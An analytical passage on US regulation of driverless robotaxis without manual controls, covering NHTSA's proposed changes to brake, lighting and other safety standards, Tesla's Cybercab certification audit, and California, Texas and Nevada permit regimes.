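A company that runs its own fleet can inspect the cars every day, clean their sensors, send staff to a stranded vehicle, and park all of the cars within hours if something goes wrong. A private owner may put off a repair or leave a camera dirty, which matters in a car that relies on cameras alone. Unlike the owner of a conventional Tesla, a Cybercab owner can't take the wheel to get out of trouble or to drive where Tesla's software doesn't work, so they depend on Tesla to keep supporting the area where they live.

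The ban on disabling required equipment does not apply to individual owners. The ban on selling a non-compliant car stops applying once someone has bought it in good faith to use, so private owners could keep reselling Cybercabs even if NHTSA found against Tesla. In a recall, Tesla would have to find each owner and offer a remedy, probably a refund or a different car, since adding a pedal is hardly practical. Some owners might prefer to keep their cars. Any customer who takes delivery while the audit is open will be buying a car whose certification NHTSA has not accepted.

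## The rewriting of US safety standards

An exemption frees one company's cars from parts of the standards for a limited time. If NHTSA changes a standard itself, any company can certify its cars to the new version and build as many as it likes, without filing monthly exemption reports. The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* pointed out that dropping the pedal rule would remove the ceiling of 2,500 vehicles a year. A car that breaches any other standard would still need an exemption and be subject to the ceiling.

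NHTSA has to publish each change to a safety standard as a proposal, take public comments and then issue a final rule. The old text stays in force until the final rule takes effect. In 2022 the agency dealt with the standards for protecting people in a crash, and in 2026 it turned to those for equipment that helps a driver avoid one.

### The 2022 rule on crash protection

In March 2022 NHTSA adapted 13 crash-protection standards to cars without manual controls. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the rule also defined "manually operated driving controls", and the current proposals all depend on that definition. Broadly, these are controls that an occupant could use to steer the car or change its speed, whether or not anyone is using them. The definition lets NHTSA add an exception for cars without such controls to any standard,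 with no need to argue about who the driver is.

The crash-protection standards were written for cars whose front left occupant sat behind a steering wheel containing an airbag. Under the 2022 rule, a front left seat without controls counts as a passenger seat and must protect its occupant as the front right seat does. This removed one of the obstacles GM had faced with its first petition.

The rule did not change the crash avoidance standards, which Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* describes as those meant to make a crash less likely. A company could now certify that a car without a steering wheel protected its occupants, but the car still needed a brake pedal, mirrors and wipers. The rule also left gaps in the crash protection standards, including those on sun visors and warning labels, which NHTSA still plans to fix.

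### What NHTSA has proposed since

In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to change the standards on gear selection, windscreens and lighting for cars without manual controls. It published the first of these proposals six months later, but the lighting proposal took 13 months.

| Standard | Proposed change for cars without manual controls | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No. 102, gear selection | No display of the gear position | Proposed 16 March 2026 |
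| Nos. 103 and 104, windscreen defrosting and wiping | Exceptions from the rules on keeping the glass clear | Proposed 16 March 2026 |
| No. 110, tyre placards | An exception for the placard on tyre pressures and loads, which normally sits by the driver's door | Proposed 1 April 2026; comments closed 1 May |
| No. 135, brakes | No brake pedal, and no hand or foot control for the parking brake | Proposed 26 June 2026; comments closed 26 August after an extension |
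| No. 108, lighting | No manual switches where software works the lights | Announced 23 October 2026; comments closed 25 November |
| Nos. 101 (controls and displays), 111 (mirrors and rear view), 126 (stability control), 201 and 208 (sun visors and warning labels) | Not yet published | Announced only |

Some of the changes are very small. For gear selection, NHTSA would add a few words to one paragraph so that a car without manual controls need not show its gear position. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) concerns a sticker. These rules protected nobody in a driverless car, but a company that ignored one would still have been selling a non-compliant vehicle.

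The lighting proposal is broader. Garner-Bunch reported that it would drop manual controls that such cars don't need. It would also let any company fit blue-green lamps that light up only while software is driving and nobody is expected to watch the road. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* reports that a car could carry four to eight of these lamps, which would have to burn steadily and switch on and off together. The lamps would be optional, so a pedestrian could not assume that a car without them had a human driver. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October, and PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels* puts the deadline for comments in November.

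NHTSA said in July that once it has finished the whole set, exemptions for individual vehicles "may no longer be necessary". That depends on the vehicle. The Cybercab has no mirrors, and NHTSA has only announced that it will revise No. 111, so final rules on the six standards in the first five rows of the table would not make the car compliant. Zoox's exemption covers No. 205, on glazing, which is not on NHTSA's July list. Baker Donelson writes that the agency plans to modify "the majority" of the provisions in that exemption. Zoox may have to fit a different windscreen, though that should be much easier than adding a pedal.

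The steering wheel has caused more confusion than any other part. Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reported that Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's head, told CNBC in July 2026 that the agency would "absolutely" consider ending requirements for one. A week later, according to Claims Journal, he told Bloomberg that the standards don't require a steering wheel but contain indirect references to one that may need adjusting. The second statement matches what NHTSA told Google in 2016. NHTSA also confirmed to Cannon (2026), in *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, that no rule requires an accelerator.

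### The brake proposal, step by step

The brake change matters most because Standard No. 135 explicitly requires a foot control. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* limits the change to vehicles that no human is ever meant to drive. A Waymo Jaguar, which keeps its pedals, would stay under the existing rules.

The proposal would no longer require a brake pedal, or a hand or foot control for the parking brake, in cars without manual controls. Onboard systems would have to apply the main brakes and the parking brake instead. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the braking signal could not come only from outside the car. Remote staff could presumably still order a stop, but the car would have to be able to brake without them, even if it lost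 its data connection.

NHTSA argues for removing the pedal partly because a passenger could press it, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the software. Google made a similar argument in 2015.

The stopping distances would stay the same, but the measurement, which now starts when someone first presses the brake control, would start when the car's electronics transmit the command to brake. The proposal would also define the "service brake control" of such a car as the part that turns this command into mechanical force, such as a linear actuator, a device that pushes in a straight line. A basic test would then run roughly as follows:

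1. The car reaches 100 km/h with cold brakes.
2. A command to brake goes out electronically, at a strength the manufacturer has specified. The present limits on pedal force don't apply.
3. Instruments record the distance from the moment of the command until the car stops.
4. The car passes if that distance is no more than 70 metres, the same limit as for a car with a pedal.

The starting point matters because a car at 100 km/h covers 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second, or 4% of the permitted stopping distance. NHTSA considers the old and new starting points equivalent for judging safety. That would seem right if "the command" meant the same thing in every car, but its meaning currently varies between cars.

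Shete, the vehicle-compliance specialist, explained in Automotive Testing Technology International why braking is hard to test in a car without a pedal. An engineer can attach a force gauge to a pedal and measure how hard the driver is braking. Without a pedal, the command might be a target deceleration, a requested torque or an actuator position, and the industry has not agreed which signal corresponds to a driver's panic braking. NHTSA would leave each manufacturer to specify the signal. An independent laboratory would then need the company's private list of signals before it could test the car.

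Shete's other example is brake fade, the loss of braking force as brakes heat up. The standard tests for it with two consecutive stops from 100 km/h on hot brakes, at least one of which must take no more than 89 metres. If software that controls deceleration detects that the car is slowing too gently, it automatically raises the brake pressure. This helps passengers but can hide how badly the brakes are fading. The proposal leaves open whether engineers should keep that correction on during the test. Testing with it on measures the car as people will ride in it, while testing with it off shows how much margin the hardware has left, so there is a case for doing both.

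The proposal would also make smaller changes. The brake warning light, which currently has to be in clear view of the driver, would have to be visible from every seat, because NHTSA tentatively concluded that passengers need the information to decide whether to use the car. NHTSA also asked whether a phone notification might work better. The parking brake of any car, driverless or not, would no longer have to work by friction, but it would still have to hold the car for five minutes on a 20% slope and stay engaged by mechanical means alone, so that a loss of power doesn't release it.

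### Where the rules stood in early December

NHTSA extended the comment period on the brake proposal by 30 days at the request of the law firm Varnum. By early December the comment periods on all six standards had closed, but the agency had not issued a final rule on any of them.

Morrison told a recent NHTSA workshop on automated driving that the agency's engineers and lawyers were working on the final versions and that he hoped to issue them soon, according to *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), a 3 December report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. He gave no date. He also said that the agency had set up a web page listing its permissions for automated vehicles on public roads and would soon publish parts of its new guidance for developers.

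Press coverage has sometimes treated proposed changes as final. Potter's October article, for example, refers to NHTSA's "earlier decision" to drop the pedal requirement, when the agency had only proposed to. Sidley warned manufacturers in June that the existing brake rules apply until a final rule takes effect, and that in the meantime they would have to seek an exemption. Tesla takes the contrary view and has been carrying passengers in the Cybercab since September on that basis.

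### A test of the driving

These proposals don't test whether a car drives well. According to Sidley, NHTSA acknowledged that its brake change would not check whether a car brakes when it should. Waymo's recent problems involved its software's decisions, which the brake standard doesn't test. According to Claims Journal, the company recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

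NHTSA is working on separate performance standards for automated driving. Morrison told Bloomberg that the agency would begin by asking the public and industry to help identify "behavioral competencies", the things an automated car must be able to do, and tests to measure them. NHTSA had planned to publish that request in October 2026. After that, the agency must still write a proposal, take comments on it and issue a final rule. Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

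Because the Safety Act requires objective standards, Morrison wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether its car passes. That is hard to achieve for driving behavior. A test of how a car behaves near a school bus, for example, must specify the bus, its position, its lights, the approach speed and what counts as a pass. Such an exact test is also easier to prepare for. A company might train its car to handle the published scenario, only for the car to fail when the bus is parked on a bend.

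So far, NHTSA has responded by staging varied traffic scenes with many vehicles and pedestrians whose movements testers can arrange. IT之家 reports that the agency has already run pilot tests of intersection scenarios at its own site with several automated-driving companies it has not named. The work is part of A2SCEND, the $5 million consortium that NHTSA funds with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, a body linked to the engineering society SAE.

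NHTSA announced the three-year A2SCEND project at the end of July 2026. If work began promptly, the project would run until about the middle of 2029, some six months after the date by which Morrison wants the standards finished. To meet that date, NHTSA will have to write the standards before the project ends.

Companies may be able to certify cars without pedals long before the driving tests exist. If NHTSA issues the first final rules around the turn of the year, the gap could last about two years, though it will be shorter for many designs because NHTSA has not yet proposed a rule on mirrors. During the gap, like Waymo's cars today, a purpose-built robotaxi would face no federal cap, exemption terms or federal driving test. NHTSA would still receive crash reports and could order recalls.

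On the day it published the brake proposal, NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, the voluntary national oversight program it had proposed in January 2025. Participating companies would have accepted reporting and public disclosure in return for possible exemptions. Crowell & Moring reports that industry groups thought the burdens outweighed the benefits and that NHTSA expected "sparse participation". The National Safety Council, a safety charity, had wanted a mandatory program because it did not think unproven technology belonged on unpredictable public roads. NHTSA's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a voluntary program with few participants would oversee little, but it doesn't explain why the agency rejected a mandatory one.

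### Objections to the order of events

State officials objected to the brake proposal. AAMVA (2026) asked NHTSA to postpone the change until the agency had settled how passengers and emergency crews could stop and control a car without a brake pedal.

The proposal doesn't require a way for passengers to stop the car. Companies may fit a stop button, but NHTSA wrote in a footnote that it was "taking no position at this time" on how passengers should order a stop or how the software should respond. When a passenger presses the button, one car might stop in its lane, while another might drive on to the next safe place. AAMVA called this a severe risk to public safety.

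NHTSA says it will use its defect powers for now and address the question in the later performance standards. Its reluctance is understandable, because an immediate stop on a fast road could be worse than driving on, and the right response depends on software the agency doesn't yet know how to test. But NHTSA could require a clearly marked stop control in every car without specifying how the car must pull over. Frightened passengers would then at least not have to search for one.

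AAMVA's argument that first responders need manual controls to manage a vehicle at the scene of an accident or fire is partly misdirected. A brake pedal alone wouldn't let a firefighter move a car, and no federal standard has ever required the steering wheel and accelerator that would. Crews need a way to immobilise the car and to move it, including when the power has failed and the parking brake is holding mechanically. Morrison has acknowledged the practical problem, telling Bloomberg that emergency crews don't bring extra people to drive vehicles away. City transport officials have also pressed the issue in NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026). NHTSA is covering responders in its new guidance, along with remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, but guidance does not bind companies the way a standard does.

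The Next Web expected safety advocates to object that removing physical controls leaves fewer ways to cope with a failure. The proposal offers some protection against brake failure, because it keeps the stopping-distance limits, including one for a car that has lost power assistance. It offers none if the brakes work but the software fails to apply them. A pedal could help in that case if a passenger in the front left seat noticed the danger in time, but few robotaxi companies would want to depend on that, and NHTSA regards a passenger's ability to press the pedal as a hazard in itself.

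A better argument for delay is that the pedal rule limits how many unproven cars reach the road, though it was never intended to. A company that builds cars without a pedal needs an exemption, which comes with a cap and conditions. Removing the rule removes those controls before NHTSA has anything to replace them. But a company can already avoid the cap by leaving the pedals in, as Waymo has with thousands of cars. Keeping the obsolete rule therefore limits only some of the companies that use unproven driving software, and not necessarily those with the least safe software.

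Defect enforcement is a weak substitute for a test before sale, because NHTSA usually looks for a defect only after cars have done something dangerous. Software updates make repairs faster, but they don't protect people endangered before the defect was found.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could raise the cap without waiting for NHTSA. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the cap in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never voted on its own version. A House bill of the same name in early 2026 proposed a cap of 90,000. It would also have required companies to prepare a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

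Another proposal, the BUILD 250 Act, would require a safety case for automated commercial vehicles such as trucks and buses. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure released a draft on 18 May 2026. According to Baker Donelson, a manufacturer would have to show that its vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. The safety case would cover the hardware and software, the ODD, testing and cybersecurity, and explain how the vehicle recognises the limits of its ODD, responds to pedestrians and cyclists, and brings itself to a safe stop.

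Baker Donelson likens the draft bill's approach to the reasoning behind Zoox's exemption, but NHTSA compared Zoox's car with a car that meets the standards, which could be running the same software. The draft bill compares an automated vehicle with a human driver, so a company whose software drove badly would fail no matter how good its cars' brakes were. This is much closer to what critics of the Zoox decision wanted.

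Companies have also lobbied for federal legislation. Bloomberg News' *DOT Moves to Scrap Brake Pedal Rule for Autonomous Vehicles* reported that Elon Musk weighed in on revisions to a bill in 2025, and that the trade association representing Waymo and Zoox had urged Congress to set a national framework. The law firm Covington's June 2026 review, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*, still described openings for industry to influence legislation. After NHTSA granted the Zoox exemption at the end of July, Baker Donelson wrote that efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled. The cap therefore remains at 2,500 vehicles a year for any company that needs an exemption on the grounds Zoox used.

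## California: separate permits for testing, driverless operation and paid rides

A federal exemption lets Zoox build and run a car without manual controls, but it doesn't entitle the company to run a taxi service in any state. In California, a robotaxi company needs permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may drive on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates limousines and Uber, decides whether they may carry passengers and charge them. Both agencies issue separate permits for trials and regular service. They also distinguish between cars with and without a safety driver, an employee in the driver's seat who can take over.

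### The permits in order

The DMV issues three permits. A company first tests with a safety driver, then applies to test without one (California DMV, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*). The third permit is for regular service, which the agency calls deployment (California DMV, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*). The CPUC runs four programs alongside these, two for free rides and two for paid rides (CPUC, 2022). It created the paid programs in November 2020, and companies in them also need a charter-party carrier permit, the kind limousine firms hold (CPUC, 2020).

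| Permit | Issued by | Safety driver | May the public ride? | Fares | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered testing | DMV | Required | Yes, free | No | Tests under controlled conditions, a safety case, trained drivers, $5 million in insurance or an equivalent |
| Drivered pilot | CPUC | Required | Yes, but strangers may not share a car | No | A DMV testing permit; quarterly data |
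| Driverless testing | DMV | Not required | Yes, free | No | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, an updated safety case, federal compliance or an exemption, a plan for emergency crews, the same insurance |
| Driverless pilot | CPUC | Not required | Yes, but strangers may not share a car | No | A DMV driverless testing permit; quarterly data |
| Deployment | DMV | Depends on the vehicle | Yes | Yes, if the CPUC agrees | 50,000 miles of testing, without a driver if the service will have none; a safety case; federal compliance or an exemption; insurance; quarterly reports |
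| Drivered deployment | CPUC | Required | Yes, and strangers may share | Yes | A DMV deployment permit; expanded quarterly data |
| Driverless deployment | CPUC | Not required | Yes, and strangers may share | Yes | A DMV deployment permit for driverless cars; a passenger safety plan; expanded quarterly data |

A company with a testing permit may not charge members of the public or receive any other compensation for carrying them. This ban is broader than the one in Zoox's first federal exemption, which did not seem to stop a hotel from paying for its guests' rides. A company that wants any income from driverless rides therefore needs a deployment permit from each agency.

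The main evidence is the safety case, a type of documented argument that some bills in Congress would also require. It must cover equipment faults, hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations. For a driverless car, it must also state the average and maximum delay on the link between the car and its remote staff. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it.

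This review covers how well the car drives, a question that NHTSA said it had no authority to press when it exempted Zoox. But California has no numerical pass mark either. The 50,000-mile requirement sets a minimum amount of practice in the area and conditions where the company wants to operate. Road deaths are so rare per mile that a company could complete those miles without a fatal crash even if its software were far more dangerous than a human driver.

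Testing permits last two years, while deployment permits do not expire. A company with a deployment permit must send the DMV a copy of each crash report it files with NHTSA. Every quarter it must also report the miles each car has driven, failures of the driving system, and "immobilizations", meaning cases where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. Because the DMV receives both crash reports and mileage, it can calculate a crash rate for each company, which NHTSA cannot do from its crash reports alone.

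### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The California DMV published a rewrite of its rules in April 2025 and revised it twice after public comments, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). It adopted the final version on 28 April 2026. Much of the news coverage was about heavy trucks, which the old rules had excluded, but the rules for robotaxis also changed substantially.

Companies used to file an annual count of "disengagements", times when the software stopped driving or a person took over. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reported that the December 2025 draft replaced the count with reports of system failures, monthly during driverless testing and quarterly in deployment. The old count was a poor guide to safety because a company with cautious safety drivers would look worse than one with careless drivers.

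The new rules also address how emergency crews can control a car with no pedals, a question NHTSA left open in its brake proposal. Since July 2026, remote staff have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. They must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. A steering wheel is one way to meet this requirement, but a car without one can meet it through its remote staff.

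Emergency officials can now also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. Such a message might have helped when a Zoox car drove into a fire scene in Las Vegas in June, because the car could have avoided the area without recognising the smoke. These messages can't help in the first minutes of an emergency, before officials have sent one.

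Police could not easily ticket a car with no driver, but they can now issue the company a notice of noncompliance. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the case as urgent. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that the agency can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions when safety requires it.

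None of this changed the CPUC's requirements, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes. The CPUC is revising those in a separate proceeding, which it opened in August 2025. Its subjects include partnerships between robotaxi operators and other passenger carriers, privately owned automated cars that carry paying passengers, and services that use driver-assistance systems (CPUC, 2025). Commissioner Baker put forward a first proposed decision in September 2026.

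### The clause that imports federal law

To get a deployment permit, a company must certify that its cars "comply with all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards" and with California's equipment code, or produce an exemption that NHTSA has approved. The DMV's rules repeat the federal condition for any vehicle "not equipped with manual controls for completing the dynamic driving task" and require the company to show the exemption to police on request.

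Repeating the federal requirement adds no new hurdle, because California has no steering wheel or pedal requirement of its own and leaves NHTSA to decide whether a car may lack them. The clause is a formality for a Waymo Jaguar, which Jaguar has already certified, but for Zoox any federal delay also delays state approval.

The clause for driverless testing is a little looser. It allows cars that the 2015 federal law lets established manufacturers test without certification, as long as the company describes how the cars depart from the standards.

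A company can also satisfy either clause with its own certification, whether or not NHTSA agrees with it, as Zoox did for its first California permit. The DMV has no separate procedure for checking brakes or mirrors, but it can suspend a permit after 30 days' notice if the application contained incorrect or misleading information.

The rules on safety drivers create a further problem for cars without controls. The DMV defines the driver's seat as a position from which a person can perform the driving task, so a Zoox doesn't have one. A company can't use such a car to drive the first 50,000 miles or to carry passengers under either of the CPUC's drivered programs. The mileage rule applies to the manufacturer, not to a particular model, so a company can drive those miles in conventional cars fitted with its software. But it then needs a second fleet, and it must keep the drivered testing permit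 for as long as it holds the driverless one.

### Waymo and Zoox on the same steps

| Step | Waymo, in conventional cars | Zoox, in its own car |
|---|---|---|
| Testing without a driver | October 2018 | By March 2023 |
| Fares with a safety driver | February 2022 | Impossible without a driver's seat |
| Free driverless rides for the public | November 2022 | After NHTSA's exemption of August 2025 |
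| Fares without a driver | August 2023 in San Francisco, March 2024 in Los Angeles | Not by late November 2026 |

Waymo received the state's first driverless testing permit at the end of October 2018. The permit covered day and night driving on city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits up to 65 mph, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). The CPUC issued its first permits for paid rides with a safety driver in February 2022. Waymo's driverless pilot dates from 18 November that year, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. On 10 August 2023 the commission let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco.

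That took Waymo about four years and nine months from its first driverless testing permit, in cars whose equipment no regulator had questioned. A newcomer would probably need less time, since for the first two of those years the CPUC had no paid program to join and Waymo's software was still immature. The later steps went faster. Waymo started its Los Angeles service in October 2023, won approval to charge there five months later and opened it to everyone in November 2024 (Hall, 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*). By November 2025, Waymo was giving more than a million rides a month in the two regions, according to CBS News.

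Zoox has moved more slowly. In late November 2026 it was charging passengers in Las Vegas, but its San Francisco service was still a free program for early riders. It had just started driving its own car in Santa Monica, next to Los Angeles, where it would carry only employees and their families and friends. Hall reports that Zoox had run a test fleet in the Los Angeles area since spring 2025 and planned to open a public waiting list there in 2027.

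Zoox's San Francisco service fits the free driverless tier, which requires a driverless testing permit from the DMV and a driverless pilot permit from the CPUC. To charge fares, Zoox needs a deployment permit from each agency. When Zoox won its commercial exemption in July, it said it was working with California's regulators on the requirements for paid rides, Smart Cities Dive reported.

Some of this delay comes from the missing controls:

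- NHTSA barred Zoox from charging fares until 31 July 2026, so California permits for paid rides would have been useless before then.
- Zoox needs NHTSA's agreement to operate its car in a new area, while Waymo can enter a new city without asking the agency.
- Zoox could not earn fares in its own car with a safety driver on board, as Waymo could for 17 months before its cars in San Francisco went fully driverless for paying customers.

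The other requirements would apply to any driverless car. Waymo also had to collect test miles, make a safety case to the DMV and meet the CPUC's requirements for carrying passengers. The DMV has 30 business days to tell a company whether a deployment application is complete and another 30 to list any faults in it. It can't approve a driverless service until 30 days after a public notice. Since the end of July, Zoox has had a federal exemption that permits fares, so it has mostly been waiting for the state process since then. A Zoox vehicle with a steering wheel would still have had to go through that process, but the company could have started it years earlier.

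### Tesla

It is unclear whether Tesla has applied for any of California's driverless permits. The CPUC's public list shows only issued permits, not pending applications. When the Cybercab entered service in September 2026, Tesla's robotaxi network covered cities in Texas and Florida but none in California. Tesla has sought to influence the state's rules, filing comments in the CPUC's new proceeding in February (Tesla, 2026).

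To get a California permit for the Cybercab, Tesla would have to collect the first 50,000 miles in conventional cars, such as the Model Y, and then certify to the DMV that the Cybercab meets federal standards while NHTSA was still auditing that claim. The DMV could accept the certification, as it did from Zoox, or ask for more information before deciding. If NHTSA later found against Tesla, the company would also lose the basis for its state permit. Tesla has not had to go through this process in Texas so far.

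### How the state withdraws or narrows a permit

In early October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The CPUC had given Cruise permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco less than eleven weeks before the suspension.

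The second reason mattered as much as the first because the DMV depends on companies to report their own failures, and officials said Cruise had not told them at first about the dragging. Under the 2026 rules, misrepresenting safety information is still a ground for immediate suspension. The rules replace the vaguer ground, that the cars are "not safe for the public's operation", with a finding of "imminent hazard", which the DMV defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if it waits for an investigation to finish.

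Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers but never returned to driverless service. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024. In August 2026, the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still listed a Cruise permit as suspended.

The DMV used a narrower measure against Waymo on 11 November 2026, when it barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. That week three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around a rolling roadblock by the highway patrol. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May, and that it now called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard. The order will stand until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo can demand a hearing, which the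 DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

Under California's order, Waymo's cars could still drive on city streets. The company then stopped its freeway rides in every market, although the order applies only in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It was the second such halt of the year.

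NHTSA could not have done the same so quickly, because Waymo's cars do not need an exemption that the agency could restrict. The California permit serves the same purpose for Waymo as the federal Operational Authorization does for Zoox. Zoox's cars in California are subject to both.

Manual controls also affect how a company recovers from such an order. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits. Waymo can presumably still test its fix on freeways with a safety driver, as Cruise could on city streets in 2023. Zoox would have to use its conventional test cars, whose brakes, weight and sensor positions may differ from those of its robotaxi. One partial restriction in the new rules, putting a test driver back in the car, isn't possible in a Zoox, though the DMV could require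 other staff to ride along.

### Complaints about two agencies

Companies have to wait for one agency and then the other. Waymo told CBS News in November 2025 that it expected its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, but the CPUC's approval came almost nine months after the DMV's. Waymo caused some of that gap by not filing its request with the CPUC until 2026. Even so, the CPUC was reviewing the same cars in the same places, and the two agencies could do much of this work at the same time.

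Requiring two reviews seems reasonable. A car can drive well and still strand a passenger or be inaccessible to someone who uses a wheelchair, and the DMV's engineers are probably not the best people to judge those problems. The CPUC has licensed passenger carriers for decades. The split works less well for problems that affect neither the car's safety nor its passengers, such as a robotaxi blocking a bus lane.

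Cities bear most of those problems but issue none of the permits. The DMV requires a company to notify local authorities before deployment of the area and roads it will use, its start date and its hours. A testing notice must also state how many cars the company will use, but a deployment notice need not, even though a paid service is likely to have far more cars. The DMV's quarterly immobilization reports now supply part of the data on obstructed streets that San Francisco had asked NHTSA to collect, though they would not include a car that blocks a lane for five minutes and then drives away. The city's transport agency has continued to press its views in the CPUC's new proceeding, where it filed *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

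Santa Monica has fought over land use, the one thing it does control. Residents near two Waymo charging lots complained about beeping, glare and cars queuing in alleys, and some physically blocked the cars. In November 2025 the city council voted 6–0 to declare the lots' overnight operations a public nuisance. Waymo sued, the city countersued, and a judge barred the overnight work in July 2026, but an appeal court put that order on hold in September. Zoox arrived two months later with a small fleet and a promise to listen to residents. The city manager welcomed what he called a "measured, collaborative approach", though the law did not require Zoox to take it.

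## Texas and Nevada: fewer permits before paid service

Texas and Nevada require fewer approvals than California, which has separate permits for testing, driverless operation and paid rides. Both states had a robotaxi without manual controls carrying paying passengers by early September 2026. Zoox was the first to charge for rides, in Las Vegas in August, and Tesla's Cybercab followed in Austin on 3 September.

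### Texas before and after Senate Bill 2807

Until recently, a company needed no permit to run driverless cars in Texas. Under the old law, passed in 2017 and reproduced in Justia's *2023 Texas Statutes* (2023), an automated car could operate with or without a human in it if it could obey traffic law, carried a recording device, complied with the federal standards, and was registered and insured. The law also barred state agencies and cities from adding their own rules, so no agency could make a company show that it met these conditions before it started.

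The legislature changed this in 2025 with Senate Bill 2807. The bill's sponsor had aimed it at something else, the employment status of truck drivers whose firms install safety equipment, and his statement of purpose in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) never mentions automated cars. The final text of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires any company that carries passengers or goods commercially without a human driver to hold an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). The company has to file:

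- its contact details, and the identification number, year, make and model of each vehicle;
- a signed statement that each vehicle meets the old conditions and can also bring itself to a safe stop if the ADS fails;
- a certification that it has given the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews, covering how to reach the company's support staff, how to move or tow the car, and how to tell whether the software is driving.

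The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) must approve an application if the paperwork is complete. It charges no fee, and the authorization never expires, according to the department's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 28 May 2026, 90 days after the department's rules came into force. Operating without an authorization is now a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense.

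A company that sells rides through an app also needs the state's ordinary ride-hailing permit, because the bill classes it as a ride-hailing company. Texas normally requires ride-hailing cars to have four doors, but the bill waived that rule for automated cars. The waiver helped Tesla, whose Cybercab has two doors.

### Texas takes the company's word on federal standards

TxDMV does not check whether a car meets the federal standards. The company signs a loosely worded statement, and the department files it. In the statement, the company acknowledges that the car has "an automated driving system in compliance with applicable federal law". Read literally, that refers to the software and sensors, not the brake pedal, but Axios reports that companies attest to the compliance of their vehicles.

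While TxDMV was writing its rules, Austin asked it to make companies disclose when a vehicle has no driver controls, so that police, fire and ambulance crews would know what to expect. Dallas asked it to require crash histories. The department replied in *Adoption of New Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) that the legislature had not given it the power to require either. The state records a Cybercab's make and model, but its application form therefore has no place to report that the car lacks a steering wheel.

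California's clause on federal compliance doesn't involve a brake test either, so Texas gives up little at the application stage. The two states would differ if NHTSA, which is auditing Tesla's certification, ruled that the Cybercab breaches a standard. Texas law limits the grounds on which TxDMV may suspend an authorization, and a federal finding is not one of them. The department could ask Tesla for a new statement, which Tesla could hardly sign truthfully after such a ruling. If Tesla didn't supply one, the department could suspend the authorization immediately, though nobody has tested this route.

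### Suspending a company in Texas

TxDMV has a slower procedure for cars that drive dangerously. It must find that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. The steps are then as follows:

1. The department sends the company its evidence and allows a "reasonable period" to fix the problem.
2. If the company doesn't certify a fix in time, the department issues a decision to suspend, revoke or restrict.
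3. The company has 10 days to ask for a review, and the department has 10 more to complete it. The decision takes effect only when it is final.
4. The company can then demand a hearing. If the state doesn't hold one within 60 days of the final decision, the company gets its authorization back automatically.

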